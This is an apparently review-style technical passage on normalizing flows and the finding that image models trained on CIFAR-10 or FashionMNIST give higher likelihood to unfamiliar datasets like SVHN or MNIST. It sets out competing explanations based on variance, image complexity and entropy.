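| LSUN bedrooms | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| LSUN towers | 2.81 | 2.46 |
| LSUN churches | 3.08 | 2.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the improvement is 430 bits per image. Glow is much deeper than RealNVP, so the totals don't show how much the learned matrix contributes. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 compared reversing the channels, a fixed random reordering and the 1 × 1 convolution in otherwise identical networks, with three runs each. The convolution gave the best likelihoods and learned fastest, whether the coupling layers were additive or affine. It increased the number of parameters by 0.2% and the training time by about 7%.

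Both flows assign lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than PixelCNN++ does, but they generate images much faster because all the values pass through the inverse network in parallel. Glow produced a 256 × 256 image in about 0.13 seconds on a single graphics card of the time.

Kingma and Dhariwal found that samples from the full learned distribution looked noisy. They suggested that the model may overestimate the entropy of the data and so spread probability over too many images. For their best pictures, they concentrated the samples in regions of higher density, which in an additive network only requires multiplying the random latent values by a number below one, such as 0.7.

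They also trained a network on 30,000 photographs of celebrities and used it to change features such as hair colour or a smile. They averaged the latent values of faces with the feature, subtracted the average for faces without it, and moved the latent values of other faces along the difference. So, at least for aligned portraits, some directions in the latent space correspond to features people would recognise. They used the feature labels only to find these directions, not to train the network.

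### Masked autoregressive flows

Coupling flows have more in common with autoregressive models than their architecture suggests. In *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017) described a flow whose layers compute each latent value u_i as

u_i = (x_i − μ_i) · exp(−α_i)

where masked networks compute μ_i and α_i from all the earlier values x_1 to x_{i−1}. No latent value depends on a later input, so the Jacobian is triangular and the volume term is −Σ α_i. A single layer is equivalent to an autoregressive model that predicts a normal distribution for each value, with mean μ_i and standard deviation exp(α_i). Further layers then transform the latent values of the layer before, usually in reverse order. Stacking five layers allowed the flow to learn predictions with several peaks, although each layer on its own can produce only one.

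An affine coupling layer is a special case of the masked autoregressive layer. It copies the first half of the values by setting their μ and α to zero, and it computes μ and α for the second half from the first half alone. The masked autoregressive layer is more flexible because it conditions each value on all the earlier ones. Both can compute the density of an image in a single pass. A coupling flow can also sample in one pass, but a masked autoregressive flow needs a separate pass for each value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image.

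Papamakarios and colleagues compared a masked autoregressive flow and a coupling flow on CIFAR-10, using fully connected networks, which treat an image as a plain list of numbers. With ten layers each, the masked autoregressive flow reached 4.31 bits per dimension and the coupling flow reached 4.54. The coupling flow was barely better than a simple normal distribution fitted to the pixel values, which scored 4.63. Convolutional RealNVP scores 3.49. Papamakarios and colleagues caution that their coupling flow is not comparable to it, and they credit RealNVP's success to the knowledge of image structure in its design. RealNVP's likelihoods on photographs therefore seem to depend heavily on convolutions, masks and squeezes, as well as the coupling formula.

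They also suggested that replacing coupling layers with autoregressive ones would improve RealNVP. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a model for images, a masked autoregressive flow called TARFlow. It divides an image into small patches and uses transformers to predict the scale and shift of each patch from the earlier ones. TARFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, compared with 3.81 for Glow.

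To see which features of TARFlow mattered, Zhai and colleagues compared the pictures from different versions by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. TARFlow scored 5.7, a version with channel coupling 20.4, and a volume-preserving version without scaling 51.0. They trained the network for these pictures with much stronger noise than usual, because networks trained with ordinary dequantization noise ran into numerical problems during sampling and produced no sensible pictures.

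### Flows in 2025 and 2026

According to Shirvani, interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models and transformers improved, and TARFlow revived it in 2025. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scaled the design up to 3.8 billion parameters, and *STARFlow-V* (2025) extended it to video. STARFlow works on a compressed version of each image with added noise, so it doesn't give a density over pixels. Newer versions that do work on pixels, such as the one in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), also train on noisy images. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) points out that such flows give exact likelihoods only for noisy images. Its own method trains a family of invertible maps between noise levels and gives exact likelihoods for clean images.

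## The evidence that unfamiliar images receive high likelihood

Between September and December 2018, four research groups published tests of whether deep generative models can detect unfamiliar images. The groups used different networks and datasets, but all four found cases in which the likelihood failed to identify such images. Nalisnick and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, mainly on Glow.

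### Glow on familiar and unfamiliar images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, then computed the likelihoods of test images from the same dataset and from another dataset with the same format. Their CIFAR-10 network was a smaller version of Glow that fit on one graphics card. It had no actnorm and used 24 coupling layers, compared with 96 in Kingma and Dhariwal's original network. It scored 3.46 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, close to the original's 3.35.

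| Network trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

On average, the CIFAR-10 network gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training photographs. Its scores on training and test photographs differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension, so memorisation raises the training likelihood only slightly, if at all.

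The house numbers are still unfamiliar to the CIFAR-10 network in the sense that it needs about 1,020 more bits per image for them than a network trained on SVHN, which needs 2.057 bits per dimension. Bishop's rule doesn't detect this difference because it compares images under a single network.

A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms of the individual likelihoods. The histogram for the SVHN house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihoods than the one for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the same was true of the handwritten digits compared with the clothes. Other training sets gave similar results. A Glow network trained on CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to faces. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the two CIFAR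 sets.

The effect disappeared when they swapped the datasets and trained on SVHN or MNIST instead.

Nalisnick and colleagues observed the same behaviour in RealNVP, a variational autoencoder and an autoregressive network called Gated PixelCNN. The Gated PixelCNN result doesn't directly cover the changes that Salimans and colleagues made in PixelCNN++.

### Training time, ensembles and plain images

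Stopping training earlier would not have made the network rank the images correctly. Nalisnick and colleagues recorded the scores of both datasets throughout training, and SVHN always had the lower number of bits per dimension.

They also trained five Glow networks from different random starting weights and averaged the likelihoods. The histograms hardly changed. This test is weaker than it may seem, because the average will be high if even one of the five networks assigns a high likelihood to an image of a house number. The average of five positive numbers is at least a fifth of the largest, so the ensemble's log-likelihood for an image is at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits below that of the network that scores the image highest.

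The most likely images tested were completely plain. A grey image in which every value is 128 scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 network, or about 1,800 bits in total, compared with 10,600 for an average CIFAR-10 test photograph. An all-black image scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST network. The networks did give very low likelihoods to some unfamiliar images. Images of random values scored 15.773 under the CIFAR-10 network and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST network, both worse than the 8 bits per dimension of uniform guessing.

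Nalisnick and colleagues also computed the scaling factors in Glow's coupling layers with an exponential, which has no upper limit, whereas Kingma and Dhariwal's published code keeps these factors below one. They report that keeping the factors below one does not remove the problem. In their networks, the volume term accounted for the higher likelihoods of the house-number images, but a version with the same volume term for every image also assigned them higher likelihoods.

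### Evidence from PixelCNN++

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) included PixelCNN++ in a benchmark of many detection methods. Each test uses three datasets: one to train the network, one that supplies outliers for choosing the threshold, and one that supplies outliers not used in either step. For example, a threshold chosen to separate CIFAR-10 from random noise might then be tested on separating CIFAR-10 from other photographs.

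Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such combinations for each method, with equal weight on familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy of PixelCNN++ was surprisingly low on average, and in some settings it was worse than guessing. Poor training probably doesn't explain this, because their PixelCNN++ reached 2.98 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images, close to the original's 2.92. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, did better on every training dataset when they used its reconstruction error as the score.

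The benchmark didn't include SVHN and measured accuracy at a single threshold. Low accuracy can mean that the network assigns higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, or that a threshold chosen for one kind of outlier doesn't suit another. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reported AUROCs for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. It used them as the baseline for its own method, which also trains on known outliers.

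| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 0.932 |
| LSUN (places) | 0.764 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 |
| Textures | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 |
| Rademacher noise | 0.442 |
| SVHN | 0.158 |

SVHN is the only set that the network clearly ranks as more likely than CIFAR-10. To catch 95% of the house numbers in SVHN, a detector would also have to reject 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Detection is slightly below chance for Rademacher noise, in which every value takes one of two extremes at random. PixelCNN++ gives extra probability to the end values 0 and 255, so this noise may take fewer bits to encode than noise spread over the whole range.

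Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, later obtained similar results with two PixelCNN++ models, one they trained themselves and one they downloaded. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROCs were 0.155 and 0.157, close to the 0.158 that Hendrycks and colleagues found. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, they were 0.076 with dropout and 0.105 without.

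In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) examined the predictions behind the likelihoods, using a PixelCNN++ with one extra level of downsampling. A network trained on CIFAR-10 predicted centres closer to the true values on SVHN's unfamiliar house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs. It also predicted smaller scales on SVHN, which make the curves narrower. Both differences raise the likelihood of the SVHN images.

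Umapathi and colleagues also used PixelCNN++ to score images of a single colour. The log-likelihood ranged from about −20,000 to nearly 0, depending on the colour. If these are natural logarithms, a CIFAR-10 photograph at 2.92 bits per dimension would score about −6,200, so some plain images score far above photographs and others far below. The result for a single shade of grey under Glow therefore doesn't extend to every plain image under PixelCNN++.

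### AUROCs for RealNVP and Glow

In autumn 2018, *WAIC, but Why?* by Choi, Jang and Alemi reported the same failure in Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and in variational autoencoders trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. It did not test PixelCNN++. A single Glow network had an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN, 0.756 on CelebA and 0.938 on ImageNet pictures at 32 × 32 pixels. On upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs its AUROC was 0.506, so the likelihood barely distinguished them from upright ones.

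In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained RealNVP and Glow on five datasets each and tested every network on two others. Their Glow followed the reduced design of Nalisnick and colleagues but included actnorm. One of the test sets, notMNIST, contains letters in the same format as MNIST.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | RealNVP | Glow |
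|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.721 | 0.802 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 0.9999 | 1.000 |

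The two architectures give similar values for all ten pairs, and both assign higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images in the same three. In those three pairs, the unfamiliar images are digits. Kirichenko and colleagues write that flows consistently assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data unless they are trained on MNIST or SVHN. Their table doesn't quite support this, since networks trained on CelebA assign lower likelihood to CIFAR-10, and networks trained on FashionMNIST do the same with notMNIST.

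Different research groups have obtained similar results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With Glow, Bergamin and colleagues obtained 0.063 with each of two training algorithms, although they followed Kirichenko and colleagues' code, so the two measurements are not fully independent. Choi and colleagues found 0.075 using a separate implementation. The PixelCNN++ results are less extreme, at about 0.16 for each of the three networks.

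Values nearer the middle of the scale vary more between studies. For a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, Choi and colleagues found 0.756 and Kirichenko and colleagues found 0.529. Differences in how the two groups cropped and shrank the portraits may explain the gap, since resizing can change an image's likelihood. Bergamin and colleagues analysed the effect of preprocessing on this pair of datasets separately.

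### Why reversing the rule fails

An AUROC of 0.055 means that a random house-number image has a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in only 5.5% of pairs. The likelihood therefore distinguishes the two datasets well, but Bishop's rule of rejecting low likelihoods uses it in the wrong direction. A detector that rejected high likelihoods instead would have an AUROC of 0.945 on these datasets.

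The reversed detector would do badly on other images, even with the same network. Reversing the rule turns every AUROC into one minus its old value:

| PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, tested on | Reject low likelihoods | Reject high likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.236 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The user can't choose the right direction without knowing in advance whether house numbers or photographs of places will appear. A user who knew this could collect examples and train an ordinary classifier to recognise them.

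### Higher averages, overlap and systematic inversion

Researchers often say that a model "assigns higher likelihood" to unfamiliar data, which can refer to several findings. The weakest is a higher average likelihood. Suppose three familiar images score 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, and three unfamiliar ones score 1.9, 3.5 and 3.6. The unfamiliar images have the lower average, 3.0 against 3.2, because of one very easy image. The other two score worse than every familiar image, and the AUROC is 0.67. For the network trained on ImageNet, Nalisnick and colleagues report modestly higher likelihoods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but without an AUROC it is unclear how often a CIFAR image outranks an ImageNet image.

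Overlap means that the two histograms cover much the same range, so the likelihood can't be used to separate the datasets. The clearest case is CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of about 0.52 under both PixelCNN++ and Glow, which is close to chance. This is less surprising than a backwards ranking, since both datasets consist of small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects.

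There is strong evidence of a systematic inversion, in which most unfamiliar images receive higher likelihoods than most familiar ones, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA and tested on SVHN, and for networks trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Even in these cases, the likelihoods overlap somewhat. If both histograms were bell-shaped and equally wide, an AUROC of 0.055 would put their peaks about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and PixelCNN++'s AUROC of 0.158 would put them about 1.4 apart. Many SVHN images would then have likelihoods ordinary for a CIFAR-10 image, particularly under PixelCNN++.

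## The view that the data are the cause

Likelihood inversion may come from the images themselves. House numbers contain less detail than photographs of animals and vehicles, so a network that has learned how neighbouring pixels usually relate can encode them in fewer bits. If this is the cause, even a network that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly might give house numbers higher likelihoods. Researchers have measured the difference between the datasets by pixel variance, compressed file size and entropy.

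### Holding the volume term constant

Nalisnick and colleagues computed the latent and volume terms of the log-likelihood separately for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, as Bishop's rule requires, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount, so the house numbers had the higher total log-likelihood.

The volume term also dominates the ranking of individual photographs. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow and by each term alone. The likelihood ranking had a Spearman correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.9975 with the volume term's ranking and 0.588 with the latent term's.

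Nalisnick and colleagues trained the constant-volume version of Glow, in which the volume term can't affect the ranking, to test whether that term causes the inversion. The model still assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, so the inversion doesn't require a varying volume term.

Flows whose volume term can't vary still assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, through the latent term. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, made CIFAR-10 photographs simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise, and scored the results with five kinds of flow, two of which have a fixed volume term. Simpler images had a higher latent density in all five, and a higher volume term in the three flows where that term varies.

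### The variance of the pixel values

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the constant-volume result with a quadratic approximation. Let P be the distribution of the training images, Q the distribution of the unfamiliar images and p the network's density. Near the average image x₀,

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀)

where g contains the slopes of the log-density at x₀ and the matrix C contains its second derivatives, which describe how it curves. Suppose that both datasets have the average x₀. The slope term then averages to zero for each of them, and the first term cancels in the difference:

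E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

Here Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The averages of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are fairly close, differing by less than 38 intensity levels in every dimension.

In constant-volume Glow, log p(x) is −½‖f(x)‖² plus a constant. Nalisnick and colleagues made two further simplifications. They treated the pixel values as uncorrelated, so that only the variances matter. They also ignored the way the shifts in the coupling layers change with the image, which leaves only the 1 × 1 convolutions. The second derivative for a value in colour channel c is then −α_c², where α_c is the factor by which the convolutions together multiply a change in that channel. The difference in average log-likelihood becomes

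½ Σ_c α_c² (V_P,c − V_Q,c)

where V is the variance of a channel, added up over all 1,024 pixels, for intensities between 0 and 1.

| Channel | Variance in CIFAR-10 | Variance in SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Green | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Blue | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

SVHN should therefore have the higher average log-likelihood by ½(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) nats. Squares are never negative, so the sign of this difference doesn't depend on what the network has learned. This fits the finding that neither averaging several networks nor stopping training early removed the inversion.

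Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning it has roughly the same average and a smaller variance. The CIFAR-10 photographs can be pictured as a wide cloud of points, and the SVHN house numbers as a smaller cloud with nearly the same centre. A bell-shaped density fitted to the wide cloud is highest near the centre, where the small cloud lies. One fitted to the small cloud is low in the outer parts of the wide cloud, which is consistent with the finding that networks trained on SVHN do not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. ImageNet has a larger variance than SVHN and both CIFAR sets, and a network trained on it gives all three higher likelihoods than it gives ImageNet.

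The approximation gets these directions right, but the predicted gap seems too small. In a well-fitted constant-volume network, the squared latent values of a training photograph add up to about 3,072, one for each dimension. Within the approximation, 61.9α₁² + 59.2α₂² + 68.1α₃² is therefore about 3,072, so the predicted gap can't exceed 327 nats for any choice of the three factors. The measured gap under ordinary Glow was 2,289 nats. Unless the constant-volume gap is far smaller than that, the difference in variance explains only a small part of it.

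Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the effect of variance by graying images (moving every pixel value towards 128). This raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, as they had predicted. But graying also makes images smoother, because halving an image's contrast halves the differences between neighbouring pixels. The higher likelihoods could therefore be due to smaller variance, greater smoothness or both.

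### Likelihood and compressed size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues compared the likelihoods that Glow and PixelCNN++ networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave to twelve datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and clothes on black backgrounds. Colourful pictures with detailed backgrounds, such as traffic signs, came near the bottom, and random noise came last.

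The noise and single-colour sets test the variance explanation. In the noise set, every value is an independent random number from 0 to 255. In the single-colour set, each image is filled with one random colour. Any given pixel value therefore has the same average and variance in both sets. On the scale of the table above, the variance is about 85 per channel, which is more than in CIFAR-10. If variance decided the likelihood, the two sets would be equally likely, and both would be less likely than CIFAR-10. Instead, nearly all the single-colour images are more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, and all the noise images are less likely.

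Serrà and colleagues also varied image complexity in steps. They divided noise images into square blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and replaced the values in each block with their average. The likelihood rose steadily with block size. Averaging reduces variance too, so this experiment alone doesn't show that complexity is responsible for the rise.

One definition of an image's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper limit. Serrà and colleagues compressed images with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for networks trained on FashionMNIST.

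These correlations pool all the datasets, so extreme sets such as noise may make them stronger. Lu and colleagues found a similar relation within the CIFAR-10 test set alone, where the images' ranks by JPEG file size and by PixelCNN++ likelihood had a correlation of 0.90. The relation also extends to newer generators. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a strong effect of complexity in diffusion models, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports one in rectified flows, a related kind of generator.

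Likelihood should bear some relation to compressed file size, because a negative log₂-likelihood is itself a code length. PNG makes small files of images whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, and PixelCNN++ and Glow need few bits for many of the same images.

### A score corrected for complexity

To remove the effect of complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtracted the compressed size from the network's code length:

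S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension and D is the number of values in the image. A higher score means less familiar. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the network and 4.4 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The likelihood makes the house number look more familiar. The corrected scores are −1.0 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the photograph now looks more familiar.

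The corrected score can also be read as a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L(x) bits per dimension corresponds to a model p₀ that gives the image the probability 2 to the power −D · L(x). Therefore

S(x) = (1/D) log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

The score compares a general model of images, the compressor, with a model of the training images, the network. It is low if training on CIFAR-10 made the network much better than the compressor at predicting the image.

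The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The corrected scores use FLIF as the compressor. Serrà and colleagues compared each unfamiliar set with the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Unfamiliar images | Compressed size alone | Glow likelihood | Glow corrected | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PixelCNN++ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.000 | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
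| MNIST | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, compressed size is about as misleading as the likelihood, even though the compressor was not trained on CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace the likelihood with almost the same results. This holds for the simplest datasets, but not for traffic signs or faces, which are less familiar than CIFAR-10 according to the likelihood but more familiar according to compressed size. The likelihood therefore contains some information about the training data that compressed size lacks, and the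 correction makes that information easier to see.

The corrected score depends on the compressor. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.787 with PNG, 0.974 with JPEG2000 and 0.950 with FLIF. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it was 0.841, 0.493 and 0.997, in the same order. JPEG2000 was therefore the best of the three on the first pair of datasets but no better than guessing on the second.

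Later tests showed that the correction can also make detection worse. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, applied it to a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.063 to 0.835. For a flow trained on SVHN, however, it fell from 0.987 to 0.771 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.996 to 0.639 on CelebA. With a network trained on SVHN, Osada and colleagues obtained a corrected AUROC of only 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Photographs of animals and vehicles have large compressed files, and subtracting that large size makes them look familiar. Complexity clearly has a strong effect on the likelihood, but it does not simply add an amount equal to the compressed size.

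### The entropy decomposition

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derived the effect of the data from the code-length equation behind maximum likelihood training. The equation holds for Q as well as for P, so

E_P[log p] = −KL(P ‖ p) − H(P)
E_Q[log p] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

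Bishop's rule needs the left side to be positive. The two KL terms normally help, because the network fits its training distribution better than an unfamiliar one. The entropy terms work against the rule if the unfamiliar images have lower entropy. The average likelihoods are inverted whenever

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p)

This can happen even with a perfect network, for which KL(P ‖ p) is zero. In the earlier example, eight outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and the most common has a probability of 1/2 while the four rarest have 1/64 each. A source that always produces the most common outcome has an entropy of zero, and its outcomes take 1 bit each to encode, compared with an average of 2 bits for the familiar source, although the two sources are quite different. If the new source always produces one of the rarest outcomes, its entropy is still zero, but each outcome takes 6 bits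 and Bishop's rule works. Low entropy therefore causes inversion only if the unfamiliar data also fall where the density is reasonably high.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of the image datasets, which are hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The Glow scores of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough calculation, which treats each network's score on test images from its own dataset as that dataset's entropy and so assumes that KL(P ‖ p) is zero.

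| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the familiar images, H(P) | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Entropy of the unfamiliar images, H(Q) | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Extra cost of unfamiliarity, KL(Q ‖ p) | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| E_P[log₂ p] − E_Q[log₂ p] | −1.075 | −1.125 |

On these figures, encoding SVHN with the CIFAR-10 network takes an extra 0.332 bits per dimension because the images are unfamiliar, but 1.407 fewer because their entropy is lower.

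The calculation may overstate the role of entropy, because a network's score is only an upper bound on the entropy. A diffusion model that Li and colleagues published in 2025 scores 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so at least 1.1 of Glow's 3.464 bits must come from poor fit or dequantization noise and belong in KL(P ‖ p) rather than H(P). The entropy of SVHN is probably also lower than 2.057 bits per dimension, but by an unknown amount.

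Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a single unfamiliar image is more likely than a familiar one, which a gap between averages doesn't show. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar images are paired at random, and the familiar image's log-likelihood is subtracted from the unfamiliar one's. If these differences have a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unfamiliar image is more likely in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of the pairs. When μ is three times σ, for example, the bound is about 89%.

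They also used the decomposition to explain why likelihood ratios work. For a reference model r, such as a compressor, the average log-ratio over unfamiliar images is

E_Q[log p − log r] = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p)

The entropy of Q has cancelled, which leaves the condition that r should not fit unfamiliar images much worse than familiar ones. PNG and JPEG2000 may fail this condition if they fall further short of the best possible code on photographs of animals than on house numbers. This would explain why the correction works badly for networks trained on SVHN.

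### The separability objection

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, objected that SVHN does not sit inside CIFAR-10. The claim that it does rests on the mean and variance of each dimension separately, not on how the dimensions vary together. A small ball centred in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance in each dimension, yet the two don't touch.

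Just and Ghosal then checked whether the image datasets overlap. A flat plane in the space of pixel values completely separated MNIST from FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the best plane they found put about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images and 15% of the SVHN images on the wrong side. A neural network with three hidden units, given 30 numbers summarising each image, correctly identified 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the inversion comes mainly from how the networks are built and optimised, partly because some other models they tried ranked the datasets correctly.

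Their results rule out a literal overlap between the datasets, but separable data can still have inverted likelihoods. Suppose the familiar data follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data follow a normal distribution with half the variance and a centre shifted by 0.2 in every dimension. The shifts add up to a distance of about 11 standard deviations, so a hyperplane separates nearly all the samples. Even so, the true log density of the familiar data is on average about 707 nats higher at the unfamiliar points than at the familiar ones.

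It is unclear whether real photographs behave like this. A normal density falls off smoothly from its centre, while the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images might give house numbers zero probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that the two distributions cover the same set of possible images. They acknowledge that without this assumption KL(Q ‖ p) is infinite for a perfect network, and that Bishop's rule would then work. Because real networks give house numbers high likelihoods, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

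Both of them later worked on the study by Kamkari and colleagues, who consider it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no images. The study replaces entropy with intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still resemble the others in its dataset.

### Smoothness in a two-pixel model

Just and Ghosal's point about joint structure is a more serious problem for the variance explanation, as a model of two neighbouring pixels shows. Let the values x₁ and x₂ follow a normal distribution with averages of zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Apart from a constant, the log-density is

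−(x₁² − 1.8 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (2 × 0.19)

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². For samples from the distribution itself, x₁² and x₂² average 1 and x₁x₂ averages 0.9. The top of the fraction averages 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, and the whole term averages −1. The same formula gives the scores of other kinds of pixel pairs under this density:

| Variance of each pixel | Correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (the model's own samples) | −1.00 |
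| 0.5 | 0 | −2.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.76 |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | −0.92 |

The model assigns a much lower likelihood to independent pixels with half the variance than to its own samples, although these pixels have the same average and sit inside the training distribution in the sense used by Nalisnick and colleagues. It assigns a higher likelihood to pairs with a correlation of 0.95 than to its own samples, even if the pairs have a larger variance. At half the variance, a pair needs a correlation of about 0.69 to match the likelihood of the model's own samples.

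The reason lies in the sum and difference of the two pixels, each divided by √2. In the training distribution, the sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference a variance of only 0.1, so the log-density falls 19 times as steeply with the squared difference as with the squared sum. Making both pixels much brighter or darker than average therefore lowers the likelihood far less than an equally large contrast between them. In this model, smoothness raises the likelihood more than small variance does.

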